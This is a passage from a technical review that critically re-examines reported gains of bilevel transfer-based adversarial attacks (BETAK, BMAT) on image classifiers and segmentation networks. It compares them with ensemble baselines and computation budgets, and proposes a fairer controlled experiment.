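Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is a Euclidean length over the whole image. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.16. A perturbation that changes every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 has a length of about 12.2, roughly ten times R, so the guarantee does not cover it. The defence most likely holds up because the random noise is many times larger than the perturbation and masks its pattern.

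### BMAT's results on classifiers

In the BMAT paper, Liu and colleagues again use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with Inception-v3 as the pseudo-surrogate. They attack the same ten victim models as in their tests of extra PGD steps. They run each of six base attacks alone and with SGM, Ghost networks or MBA, which gives 24 combinations.

BMAT raises the success rate in all 240 pairings of combination and victim. The table shows some of the combinations. Each cell gives the average success rate in per cent without BMAT and then with it.

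| Base attack | Four convolutional | Three hardened | Three transformers | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 20.1 → 28.0 | 8.4 → 11.6 | 9.4 → 12.5 | 13.4 → 18.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 31.2 → 42.4 | 13.1 → 21.1 | 15.0 → 19.5 | 20.9 → 29.2 |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.2 → 51.3 | 19.3 → 27.6 | 20.8 → 25.2 | 28.5 → 36.3 |
| DIM | 42.3 → 48.9 | 19.0 → 21.5 | 16.8 → 19.1 | 27.7 → 31.7 |
| DIM with SGM | 56.0 → 62.1 | 24.4 → 27.7 | 28.9 → 30.9 | 38.4 → 42.4 |

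The gains are smaller on transformers than on convolutional networks. ViT is the hardest to fool, and no combination in the main results succeeds on more than 16.6% of images. The gains also shrink when the base attack already varies its input, as DIM does. BMAT adds 8.3 points to MI-FGSM but only 4.0 to DIM.

Better surrogates reduce the gain further. On the DRA surrogate, BMAT raises the average from 20.5% with PGD alone to 21.5%. On FAUG, which injects noise into the surrogate's internal features, BMAT raises the average from 18.4% to 21.7%.

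### How BMAT's average gains are computed

Liu and colleagues report an average relative gain for BMAT of 23.28% over the 24 combinations, and elsewhere 26.2% over 16 base attacks. Averaged over all 24 combinations and ten victims, the success rate rises from about 23.5% to 28.5%, or five percentage points.

Like the 41.45% gain over longer PGD runs, the figures appear to be averages of the relative gains on each victim. The clearest evidence comes from a test in which BMAT uses a ResNet-50 variant instead of Inception-v3. Liu and colleagues report gains of 30.17% over PGD and 58.34% over PGD with MBA in this test, and averaging the ten relative gains reproduces both numbers exactly. The same method gives about 25% for the 24 combinations, which is close to the stated 23.28% but doesn't match it.

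Averaging the relative gains across victims can give a lower figure than comparing average success rates. In the PGD test, the average success rate rises from 13.4% to 18.9%, a relative gain of 41%, compared with the reported 30.17%. Nearly half of the total increase comes from MobileNet, where success rises from 36.58% to 63.16%. On ViT it rises from 4.22% to 4.28%. Averaging the relative gains gives these two victims equal weight, so MobileNet counts for less than it would in the average success rate.

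### A missing baseline

The BMAT paper neither compares BMAT with BPA, the strongest addition in the BETAK paper, nor builds BMAT on it. The two papers share seven victims, and their plain baselines on these are close enough to judge how much this omission matters. PGD averages 15.0% in the BETAK paper and 15.1% in the BMAT paper, and MI-FGSM averages 23.4% in both, so the two tests probably use the same budget and similar images.

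With PGD, BPA averages 32.6% on the same seven victims and BMAT averages 21.0%. With MI-FGSM, they average 42.2% and 33.3%. BPA beats BMAT on all seven victims with both base attacks, and it uses only ResNet-50. The two methods change different parts of the attack, so an attacker could combine them. BMAT's five-point gain might then persist, or it might shrink as it does on better surrogates.

The baseline VMI-FGSM has an average success rate of 37.1% on the seven shared victims in the BETAK paper but 31.8% in the BMAT paper, although largely the same group wrote both. That difference is as large as BMAT's average gain. Different settings for VMI-FGSM's random sampling could explain it.

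### Segmentation

Liu and colleagues attack segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and on ADE20K, a larger set of varied scenes. They report that BMAT lowers mIoU by 43.7% on Cityscapes and 46.4% on ADE20K, again in relative terms. For Cityscapes, they craft examples on the convolutional networks FCN and DeepLabv3 and on the transformer Segformer, with GCNet as the pseudo-surrogate.

Earlier tests with MI-FGSM showed little room for improvement when convolutional surrogates are used against convolutional victims, but there is much more room with Segformer as the surrogate. The table gives mIoU after attacks crafted on Segformer, where lower values mean a stronger attack.

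| Attack | Eight convolutional victims | SETR | Segformer (surrogate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 78.10 | 76.54 |
| PGD | 32.1 | 43.16 | 1.85 |
| CosPGD | 31.5 | 43.47 | 1.70 |
| EBAD | 32.0 | 43.27 | 1.89 |
| NI-FGSM | 23.2 | 40.43 | 2.84 |
| MI-FGSM | 23.3 | 38.95 | 2.09 |
| BMAT | 11.8 | 37.52 | 2.70 |

BMAT leaves the convolutional victims with about half the mIoU that the best baseline leaves, the largest improvement in either paper. The gain appears on all eight networks, though its size varies. EBAD, an ensemble attack that also uses GCNet, does no better than PGD here, so access to GCNet was not enough by itself.

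Liu and colleagues describe this as nearly double the transferability. That is fair for the remaining score, because the best baseline leaves nearly twice as much mIoU as BMAT, but BMAT does not do twice the damage. It lowers the clean mIoU by 65.8 points, about 1.2 times the best baseline's 54.4.

BMAT gains little over MI-FGSM against SETR. With Segformer as the surrogate, it lowers SETR's mIoU by only 1.43 points more than MI-FGSM does, even though Segformer and SETR are both transformers. The extra drop is 0.40 points with FCN as the surrogate and 0.77 with DeepLabv3. Across the three surrogates and all the attacks tested, SETR keeps between 48% and 64% of its clean mIoU. Since the pseudo-surrogate is convolutional, BMAT may mainly be adding information about convolutional networks, which Segformer lacks.

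### Beside the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues' tests with their TransferAttack framework are the broadest comparison of transfer attacks, but they include neither BETAK nor BMAT. Their results can't be compared directly with those reported for BETAK and BMAT, because the images, the budget and possibly the models' weights differ. The next table shows the success rates, in per cent, of attacks that appear in both sets of results, all crafted on ResNet-50.

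| Attack | Victim or defence | BETAK or BMAT paper | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | MobileNet-v2 | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| MI-FGSM | Swin | 18.9 | 28.1 |
| MI-FGSM | HGD | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | MobileNet-v2 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | Swin | 26.1 | 53.5 |
| MI-FGSM with BPA | Inception-v3 | 47.6 | 84.9 |
| MI-FGSM with BPA | randomised smoothing | 11.4 | 33.2 |

The two sets of results do not differ by a constant factor. VMI-FGSM scores the same on MobileNet-v2 in both, but twice as high on Swin in the benchmark. MI-FGSM does worse against HGD in the benchmark despite the larger budget, so the models or images must differ as well.

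Ignoring this leads to the false conclusion that BETAK falls well short of BPA, the method it improves on. BETAK with MI-FGSM reaches 80.5% on MobileNet-v2, while BPA reaches 94.5% in the benchmark. Similarly, BMAT would seem to weaken MI-FGSM, since the two together fool ViT on 10.1% of images, while the benchmark gives 14.5% for MI-FGSM alone.

The order of the attacks varies less between tests than their scores do. Of these four attacks, BPA transfers best to Inception-v3 and MobileNet-v2 in both the BETAK paper and the benchmark, followed by LinBP, SGM and plain MI-FGSM. A ranking from one test may therefore carry over to another, at least among attacks of the same kind.

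The benchmark's best single-surrogate attacks, such as OPS and MEF, appear in neither paper's comparisons. Targeted attacks have improved even more. On MobileNet-v2, Everywhere Attack, which splits the image into small regions and feeds them to the surrogate joined together, reaches 72.7%, and CFM, which mixes features of clean images into the surrogate's layers, reaches 62.9%. BETAK's best targeted result on that network, at the same budget, is 13.1%. Differences in set-up must explain some of this gap, because the benchmark's Logit attack, which uses the same kind of loss as BETAK, reaches 16.7%. But within the benchmark, Everywhere Attack's success rate is more than four times the Logit attack's, while BETAK improves on BPA's by less than a tenth.

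Wang and colleagues warn against directly comparing attacks from different categories, because attackers can combine them. When they ran attacks under common settings, they found that several newer ones did no better than VMI-FGSM, which they attribute to unfair comparisons in earlier work. They therefore recommend comparing attacks within a category, testing how well different categories combine, and reporting the extra computation. The BETAK and BMAT papers test combinations reasonably well, since both add their method to several base attacks. However, neither paper varies the surrogate for classification, so all their ImageNet results depend on ResNet-50.

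### Runs by other authors

There is little evidence about these gains outside the original papers. The BMAT paper reruns BETAK, but two of its three authors also wrote the BETAK paper, and the rerun is part of an equal-budget test with its own settings.

*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) uses BETAK as a baseline for a newer bilevel attack, MABT, which needs no pseudo-victim. With Inception-v3 as its only pseudo-victim, BETAK's overall averages appear to be 21.0% with PGD, 30.9% with MI-FGSM, 22.2% with TIM and 33.3% with GAA, an attack that combines gradients from neighbouring points. The PGD and MI-FGSM figures are far below the 45.0% and 51.0% in the BETAK paper. This doesn't necessarily mean that the original results fail to replicate, since the original runs used two pseudo-victims and BPA. The comparison is also not a neutral test of BETAK, because it is meant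 to show that MABT is better.

### Beyond classification and segmentation

The main tests of BETAK and BMAT do not include vision-language models, which take both images and text. Wang and colleagues explain in their review that attacks often transfer between such models by exploiting the shared space in which the models represent images and text, and that attacks transfer poorly when they don't account for how the two interact. Both bilevel methods optimise a perturbation against the loss of an image model and have no term for text, so their gains on ImageNet and Cityscapes are weak evidence of how they would perform on vision-language models.

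## Do the gains come from the bilevel structure or from extra models and computation?

When Liu and colleagues compare BETAK or BMAT with a baseline, they usually change the optimisation problem, the models the attacker knows and the amount of computation at the same time. Extra models and gradients also help much simpler attacks, so a higher success rate alone does not show that the bilevel structure works.

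### What BETAK's extra models contribute

The baselines in the BETAK paper attack ResNet-50 alone, while BETAK also uses Inception-v3 and IncRes-v2 as pseudo-victims. Liu and colleagues do not test an ensemble attack on the same three networks. Three of the seven unseen victims are adversarially trained versions of the pseudo-victims' architectures.

One ablation varies only the pseudo-victims, with PGD and BPA as the baseline. The table gives success rates in per cent.

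| Pseudo-victims | Inception-v3 | IncRes-v2 | Four ordinary networks | Three hardened networks | All seven unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PGD with BPA) | 35.4 | 30.1 | 53.5 | 18.1 | 38.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 50.1 | 37.0 | 57.1 | 20.9 | 41.6 |
| IncRes-v2 | 46.6 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 23.7 | 44.5 |
| Both | 53.3 | 45.1 | 60.4 | 24.4 | 45.0 |

On the unseen victims, Inception-v3 alone adds 3.2 points and IncRes-v2 alone adds 6.1. The bilevel procedure is the same in both rows, so using IncRes-v2 instead of Inception-v3 nearly doubles the gain. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to IncRes-v2 being the more advanced network.

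Using Inception-v3 and IncRes-v2 together adds only half a point over IncRes-v2 alone. Liu and colleagues write that the pair performs better on all nine victims, but success on IncRes-v2 falls from 48.66% to 45.08% when Inception-v3 is added. The upper objective averages the two losses, so each model gets half the weight it would have alone.

There is some sign that a pseudo-victim helps more against victims from its own architecture family. On the hardened IncRes-v2, the gain with IncRes-v2 as the pseudo-victim is 2.6 times the gain with Inception-v3, while on the other six unseen victims the ratio is between 1.3 and 2.3. But the gains on the two hardened versions of Inception-v3 are also larger with IncRes-v2 than with Inception-v3, so a shared architecture is only part of the explanation.

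The two-pixel example shows why the missing ensemble baseline matters. The learned start led to an image that fooled both the surrogate and the pseudo-victim, with scores of −0.050 and −0.099. A plain ensemble attack also fools both. Three raw-gradient steps of size 0.05 on the average of the two losses end at about (−0.1, −0.037), with scores of −0.063 and −0.073. The example is far too small to predict which method would work better on real networks, but it shows that fooling a second known model does not require a hypergradient.

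### Replacing the extra model with a variant of the surrogate

Liu and colleagues tested whether BMAT depends on Inception-v3 by replacing it with versions of ResNet-50 sampled as in MBA, so that the attacker needs no second architecture.

The next table compares the success rates (%) of this version, PGD, PGD with MBA, and BMAT with Inception-v3. Both BMAT rows use PGD as the base attack.

| Attack | MobileNet | ViT | Other eight victims | All ten |
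|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 36.58 | 4.22 | 11.6 | 13.4 |
| PGD with MBA | 57.22 | 3.78 | 12.9 | 16.4 |
| BMAT with sampled ResNet-50 weights | 63.16 | 4.28 | 15.2 | 18.9 |
| BMAT with Inception-v3 | 47.52 | 5.76 | 16.4 | 18.4 |

BMAT keeps its average gain without Inception-v3, which is good evidence against the view that a second architecture does all the work.

Nearly half of that gain comes from MobileNet. MBA, which attacks the sampled networks directly with no bilevel problem, adds 20.6 of the 26.6 points that BMAT adds there. On the other nine victims, MBA adds 1.1 points to PGD's average and BMAT adds 3.2. MBA therefore does not account for all of BMAT's gain on these nine, although BMAT also takes more gradient steps.

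The description of the baseline is ambiguous. Liu and colleagues name Inception-v3 as the ensemble model for MBA, which would make PGD with MBA a two-architecture attack. But the gains from PGD with MBA are mainly on MobileNet. BMAT shows the same pattern when it uses sampled ResNet-50 weights, but not when it uses Inception-v3. The MBA row therefore probably uses only variants of ResNet-50.

Liu and colleagues report a larger gain, from 16.4% to 25.3% average success, when they run BMAT on top of PGD with MBA and use sampled weights as the stand-in. The same combination with Inception-v3 as the stand-in reaches only 20.4% in their main results. It is hard to see why removing a second architecture should add five points, and the next test suggests the opposite, so this experiment and the main one may use different settings.

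That test uses a stronger base attack, MI-FGSM with diverse inputs, and measures running time and memory for one image at a time.

| Attack | Ordinary convolutional | Hardened | Transformers | All ten | Seconds | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base attack | 56.0 | 29.6 | 27.6 | 39.5 | 0.35 | 399 |
| Base attack with MBA | 61.5 | 37.7 | 26.5 | 43.9 | 0.35 | 992 |
| BMAT, sampled ResNet-50 weights | 66.8 | 38.0 | 28.1 | 46.5 | 1.49 | 1,201 |
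| BMAT, Inception-v3 | 65.7 | 44.5 | 32.4 | 49.4 | 1.56 | 1,157 |

The average success rate rises by 9.8 points from the first row to the last. Adding MBA to the ordinary attack contributes 4.3 of these points and takes no extra time. Moving to BMAT with sampled weights adds 2.7 points and makes the attack four times slower. Replacing the sampled weights with Inception-v3 adds the last 2.8 points. Adding the parts in a different order would change the split, but in this test the bilevel procedure accounts for roughly a quarter of the gain.

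The second architecture helps most on victims unlike the surrogate. Replacing the sampled weights with Inception-v3 raises success by 6.5 points on the hardened networks and 4.3 points on the transformers, but lowers it by one point on the ordinary convolutional networks. With sampled weights alone, BMAT improves on the base attack by only 0.5 points on the transformers.

The single-surrogate tests support the claim that BMAT's gain does not require a second architecture, but not Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the gain comes mainly from BMAT's "internal coordination". A stronger test would let the MBA baseline use the same 1.5 seconds per image as BMAT, for more sampled networks or more transformed copies of the image.

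### The stand-in steers the attack

The choice of pseudo-surrogate also changes which victim models the attack fools. In tests on Cityscapes with DeepLabv3 as the surrogate, Liu and colleagues tried three alternatives to GCNet as the pseudo-surrogate. The table adds the results for GCNet and for plain MI-FGSM from their other tests. It shows the victims' mIoU under attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

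| Pseudo-surrogate | Seven convolutional networks | Segformer | SETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MI-FGSM) | 5.2 | 33.0 | 43.4 |
| FCN | 2.8 | 29.9 | 45.5 |
| PSPNet | 2.3 | 31.0 | 45.4 |
| GCNet | 2.7 | 28.5 | 42.6 |
| Segformer | 3.2 | 12.3 | 41.9 |

The largest change is on Segformer when it is the surrogate, but this is not transfer because the attacker has full access to the model. SETR is the only unseen transformer. Compared with MI-FGSM, its mIoU is 1.5 points lower when Segformer is the surrogate, but about two points higher when the surrogate is FCN or PSPNet, which makes the attack weaker than the baseline in those cases. Liu and colleagues are right that a surrogate shifts transfer towards its own family, but the shift is much smaller on another member of the family than on the surrogate itself.

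BMAT's largest reported gain is on convolutional victims with Segformer as the surrogate. An attacker who wants to fool convolutional networks would probably do better with a convolutional surrogate and no bilevel method. The attacker in this setting also knows GCNet, a convolutional network, and could attack that instead. Liu and colleagues do not report such an attack, but MI-FGSM leaves the other convolutional networks with an mIoU of only 4.2 when the surrogate is FCN and 5.2 when it is DeepLabv3, compared with 11.8 for BMAT with Segformer as the surrogate.

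EBAD, the ensemble attack that also uses GCNet, did no better than PGD in that test. If GCNet's gradient had much influence on the perturbation, EBAD's result should be closer to those from convolutional surrogates. EBAD also seems to run without momentum here, whereas BMAT builds on MI-FGSM. EBAD is therefore a weak control for how much knowing GCNet helps.

### How much plain ensembles gain

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM transfers much better when it attacks four convolutional networks instead of ResNet-50 alone. Its average success rate over the nine victims unseen in both tests, four transformers and five defences, rises from 27.7% to 52.2%. On the transformers alone, it rises from 22.8% to 54.4%. The ensemble attack computes 40 network gradients instead of ten.

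This gain is far larger than any that Liu and colleagues report for BETAK or BMAT on unseen classifiers. The benchmark uses a budget of 16/255 and BETAK's untargeted tests use 8/255, so we can't conclude that an ensemble would beat either method. But the result does show that extra models can produce gains as large as those of BETAK and BMAT.

The theory predicts diminishing returns from adding surrogates, since Yao and colleagues' 1/√N limit falls more from one surrogate to two (1 to 0.71) than from four to eight (0.5 to 0.35). The benchmark results for one network and four do not test this prediction, because the added networks also have different architectures. BETAK's ablation shows the same problem, as the second pseudo-victim adds 3.4 points if the first was Inception-v3 but only 0.5 if it was IncRes-v2.

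For targeted attacks, simply adding models can fail. MBA averages 40.7% success on the benchmark's four transformers, while the plain four-network ensemble stays below 1%. So the number of models matters less than whether the perturbation has to work across varied versions of them.

In the untargeted tests, more elaborate ensembles do little or no better than simple averaging. AdaEA and SMER, which adjust the weight of each model, have average success rates of 52.6% and 51.7% on the nine unseen victims. SVRE, which reduces the variance between the models' gradients, averages 51.4%, and CWA, which seeks flat regions that the models share, averages 43.2%. The plain ensemble averages 52.2%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that methods of this type outperform plain ensembles. Based on their figures, simple averaging seems to be an adequate control for a bilevel attack.

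A nested attack can still beat an ensemble of the same models. MGAA did so by about two points while computing a similar number of gradients. This supports the general idea of simulating transfer between known models, though MGAA does not compute a hypergradient or learn a starting point.

### What counts as the same computation?

BETAK uses 100 surrogate gradients to learn its starting point and, with two pseudo-victims, another 20 gradients on those models. Its ten-step final attack brings the total to 130, not counting back-propagation through the inner steps, while the baselines run ten steps.

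Running PGD for more steps would not close the gap, because its success rate stops rising after about ten. But an attacker can use extra gradients in other ways. VMI-FGSM, for example, samples points around the image at every step and needs only ResNet-50. In the BMAT tests it averages 28.5% on the ten victims, while MI-FGSM with BMAT averages 29.2%. They also differ by at most two points on the ordinary convolutional networks, the hardened networks and the transformers. BMAT raises VMI-FGSM further, to 36.3%, so the benefits of sampling and of a learned starting point are partly separate.

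Liu and colleagues try to equalise computation by counting backward passes, each of which computes gradients through a network once. The next table gives their results.

| Attack | Backward passes | Average success (%) | Seconds | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 8.24 | 2.68 | 3.21 |
| PGD | 40 | 8.00 | 3.15 | 3.22 |
| RAP | 40 | 5.44 | 3.07 | 3.75 |
| RAP | 400 | 9.68 | 6.91 | 5.46 |
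| BETAK | 40 | 12.06 | 6.37 | 22.69 |
| BMAT | 40 | 15.03 | 4.64 | 7.89 |

RAP is the clearest evidence that computation alone is not enough. It uses ten times as many passes as BMAT and takes longer to run, but is still more than five points behind.

However, the 40 passes do not all represent the same amount of work. For BMAT, the figure matches the 30 inner steps that learn the starting point plus the final ten. This count leaves out the gradients of the pseudo-surrogate and the matrix-vector products that the conjugate gradient solver needs.

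The running times give a rough estimate of how much computation each attack uses. Going from 10 to 40 passes adds 0.47 seconds to PGD, or about 0.016 seconds per pass, which implies a fixed overhead of about 2.5 seconds. The two RAP rows imply an overhead of about 2.6 seconds. After subtracting 2.5 seconds from each attack, PGD with 40 passes takes about 0.6 seconds, BMAT 2.1 and BETAK 3.9. On this estimate, BMAT uses more than three times as much computation as PGD at the same nominal budget, and BETAK about six times as much. This assumes that every attack has the same overhead, which may not hold for attacks that load extra models.

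The test is also unfavourable to BETAK. Its published untargeted setting takes 110 passes when counted the same way as BMAT's, so a limit of 40 cuts it to little more than a third of its normal length. Yaohua Liu is the lead author of both papers, so the rerun probably implements BETAK correctly but is not independent.

Memory is a clearer advantage for BMAT over BETAK. An ensemble attack can process its models one at a time and sum the gradients, so its peak memory can stay close to what its largest model needs.

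PGD averages 8.24% with ten steps and 8.00% with 40 in this table, but 13.37% and 13.73% in the same paper's test of attack iterations. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference or state the perturbation budget and number of images for either test. A smaller budget or a different set of images could lower all the rates.

The difference affects how large BMAT's advantage looks. BMAT's average is 18.64% in the iteration test and a fifth lower in the equal-budget test, while PGD's drops by about two fifths. BMAT therefore leads 40-step PGD by 4.9 points (36% in relative terms) in the iteration test and by 7.0 points (88%) in the equal-budget test. BMAT is ahead in both, but the size of its gain at equal computation remains uncertain.

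### Unfair comparisons elsewhere

These problems are common in research on transfer attacks. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks that Wang and colleagues list after VMI-FGSM have a lower average success rate than VMI-FGSM in their benchmark. For instance, AI-FGTM averages 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM 39.9%, compared with 52.7% for VMI-FGSM.

Input transformations show the same pattern. DEM, a 2020 attack that averages gradients over several resized copies of the image, scores 68.1%, and seven of the 15 transformations listed after it score lower. Wang and colleagues also object to papers that compare a new input transformation with gradient-based attacks, which are usually weaker, because this makes the new method look better than it is.

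They neither test nor cite BETAK, so their benchmark does not settle whether BETAK has this problem. The BETAK paper does at least include a strong recent baseline, BPA.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that a real attacker would not know the victim's training data or its list of classes, a separate criticism that applies to almost every attack discussed so far. In most of the 18 earlier attacks they tabulate, the surrogate and the victim shared the same training data and classes.

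To remove this advantage, Jalwana and colleagues downloaded about two million images from sources such as Flickr and trained their own surrogates on part of this collection. Some surrogates could only tell a single category, such as gorillas or tanks, from everything else. They trained a generator to produce perturbations that fool the surrogates, and tested the perturbations on three victim models, ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-v2. With the single-category surrogates, the victims' accuracy fell by 10.7% to 20.5% on average. The result depended on the generator as well as the surrogates, and the smaller of two generators did better.

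Jalwana and colleagues conclude that shared data and labels lead researchers to overestimate transfer. They argue that two models trained well on the same data learn roughly the same representation, whatever their architecture. This explanation is too strong as a general claim. In the BMAT tests, ResNet-50 and ViT both classify ImageNet images, yet PGD examples crafted on ResNet-50 fool ViT only 4.22% of the time, so shared data may help transfer but does not guarantee it.

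The classification tests of BETAK and BMAT all use ImageNet classifiers as surrogates, stand-ins and victims. This shared training data probably raises the baselines' success rates too, so it cannot explain the bilevel attacks' whole advantage. It could still inflate the gain, because a stand-in resembles the victims more closely when they are trained on the same images. If the victim were trained on private data with different classes, Inception-v3 might resemble it much less.

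### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive test would give every attack the same known models, for example ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and IncRes-v2, and compare at least these versions:

- a momentum attack that averages the three models' losses at every step;
- the same ensemble attack with several transformed copies of the image at each step;
- BETAK as published, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the other two as pseudo-victims;
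- BETAK with its hypergradient replaced by the pseudo-victims' ordinary gradient at the end of the inner attack.

All four attacks should use the same total computation, including second-order products and the forward passes used to choose where to truncate. With a budget of 130 network gradients, the first attack could run for 43 steps, and the second could run ten steps on four copies of the image. BETAK would need a shorter schedule than usual to stay within that budget, or the budget would have to rise for all four. Running time on the same hardware, minus fixed overhead, would be a useful second measure, because one gradient of IncRes-v2 takes more computation than one of ResNet-50.

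The victims should come from families unrelated to the known models, which rules out the three hardened Inception-type networks. Better choices would be vision transformers, adversarially trained networks of other designs, and classifiers trained on different data. The researchers should tune each attack's settings on a separate set of victims, so that no attack is tuned to the victims used for the reported results.

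If the ensemble matched BETAK on these victims, the extra models would be enough to explain its gains. If BETAK beat both ensembles, separating the surrogate from the pseudo-victims would itself help. In that case, if the fourth attack, which replaces the hypergradient, did as well as BETAK, learning the starting point would help but differentiating through the inner attack would not.

The same design would work for BMAT with sampled ResNet-50 weights, where the natural competitor is an MBA attack with an equal running time.

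The differences may be small, so the test needs enough images. If exactly one of two attacks succeeds on 20% of 5,000 images, the standard error of the difference in their success rates is about √(0.2/5000), or 0.63 percentage points. Testing on several unrelated victim models would matter more than adding images, because an advantage on only one family of models may come from the choice of surrogate.
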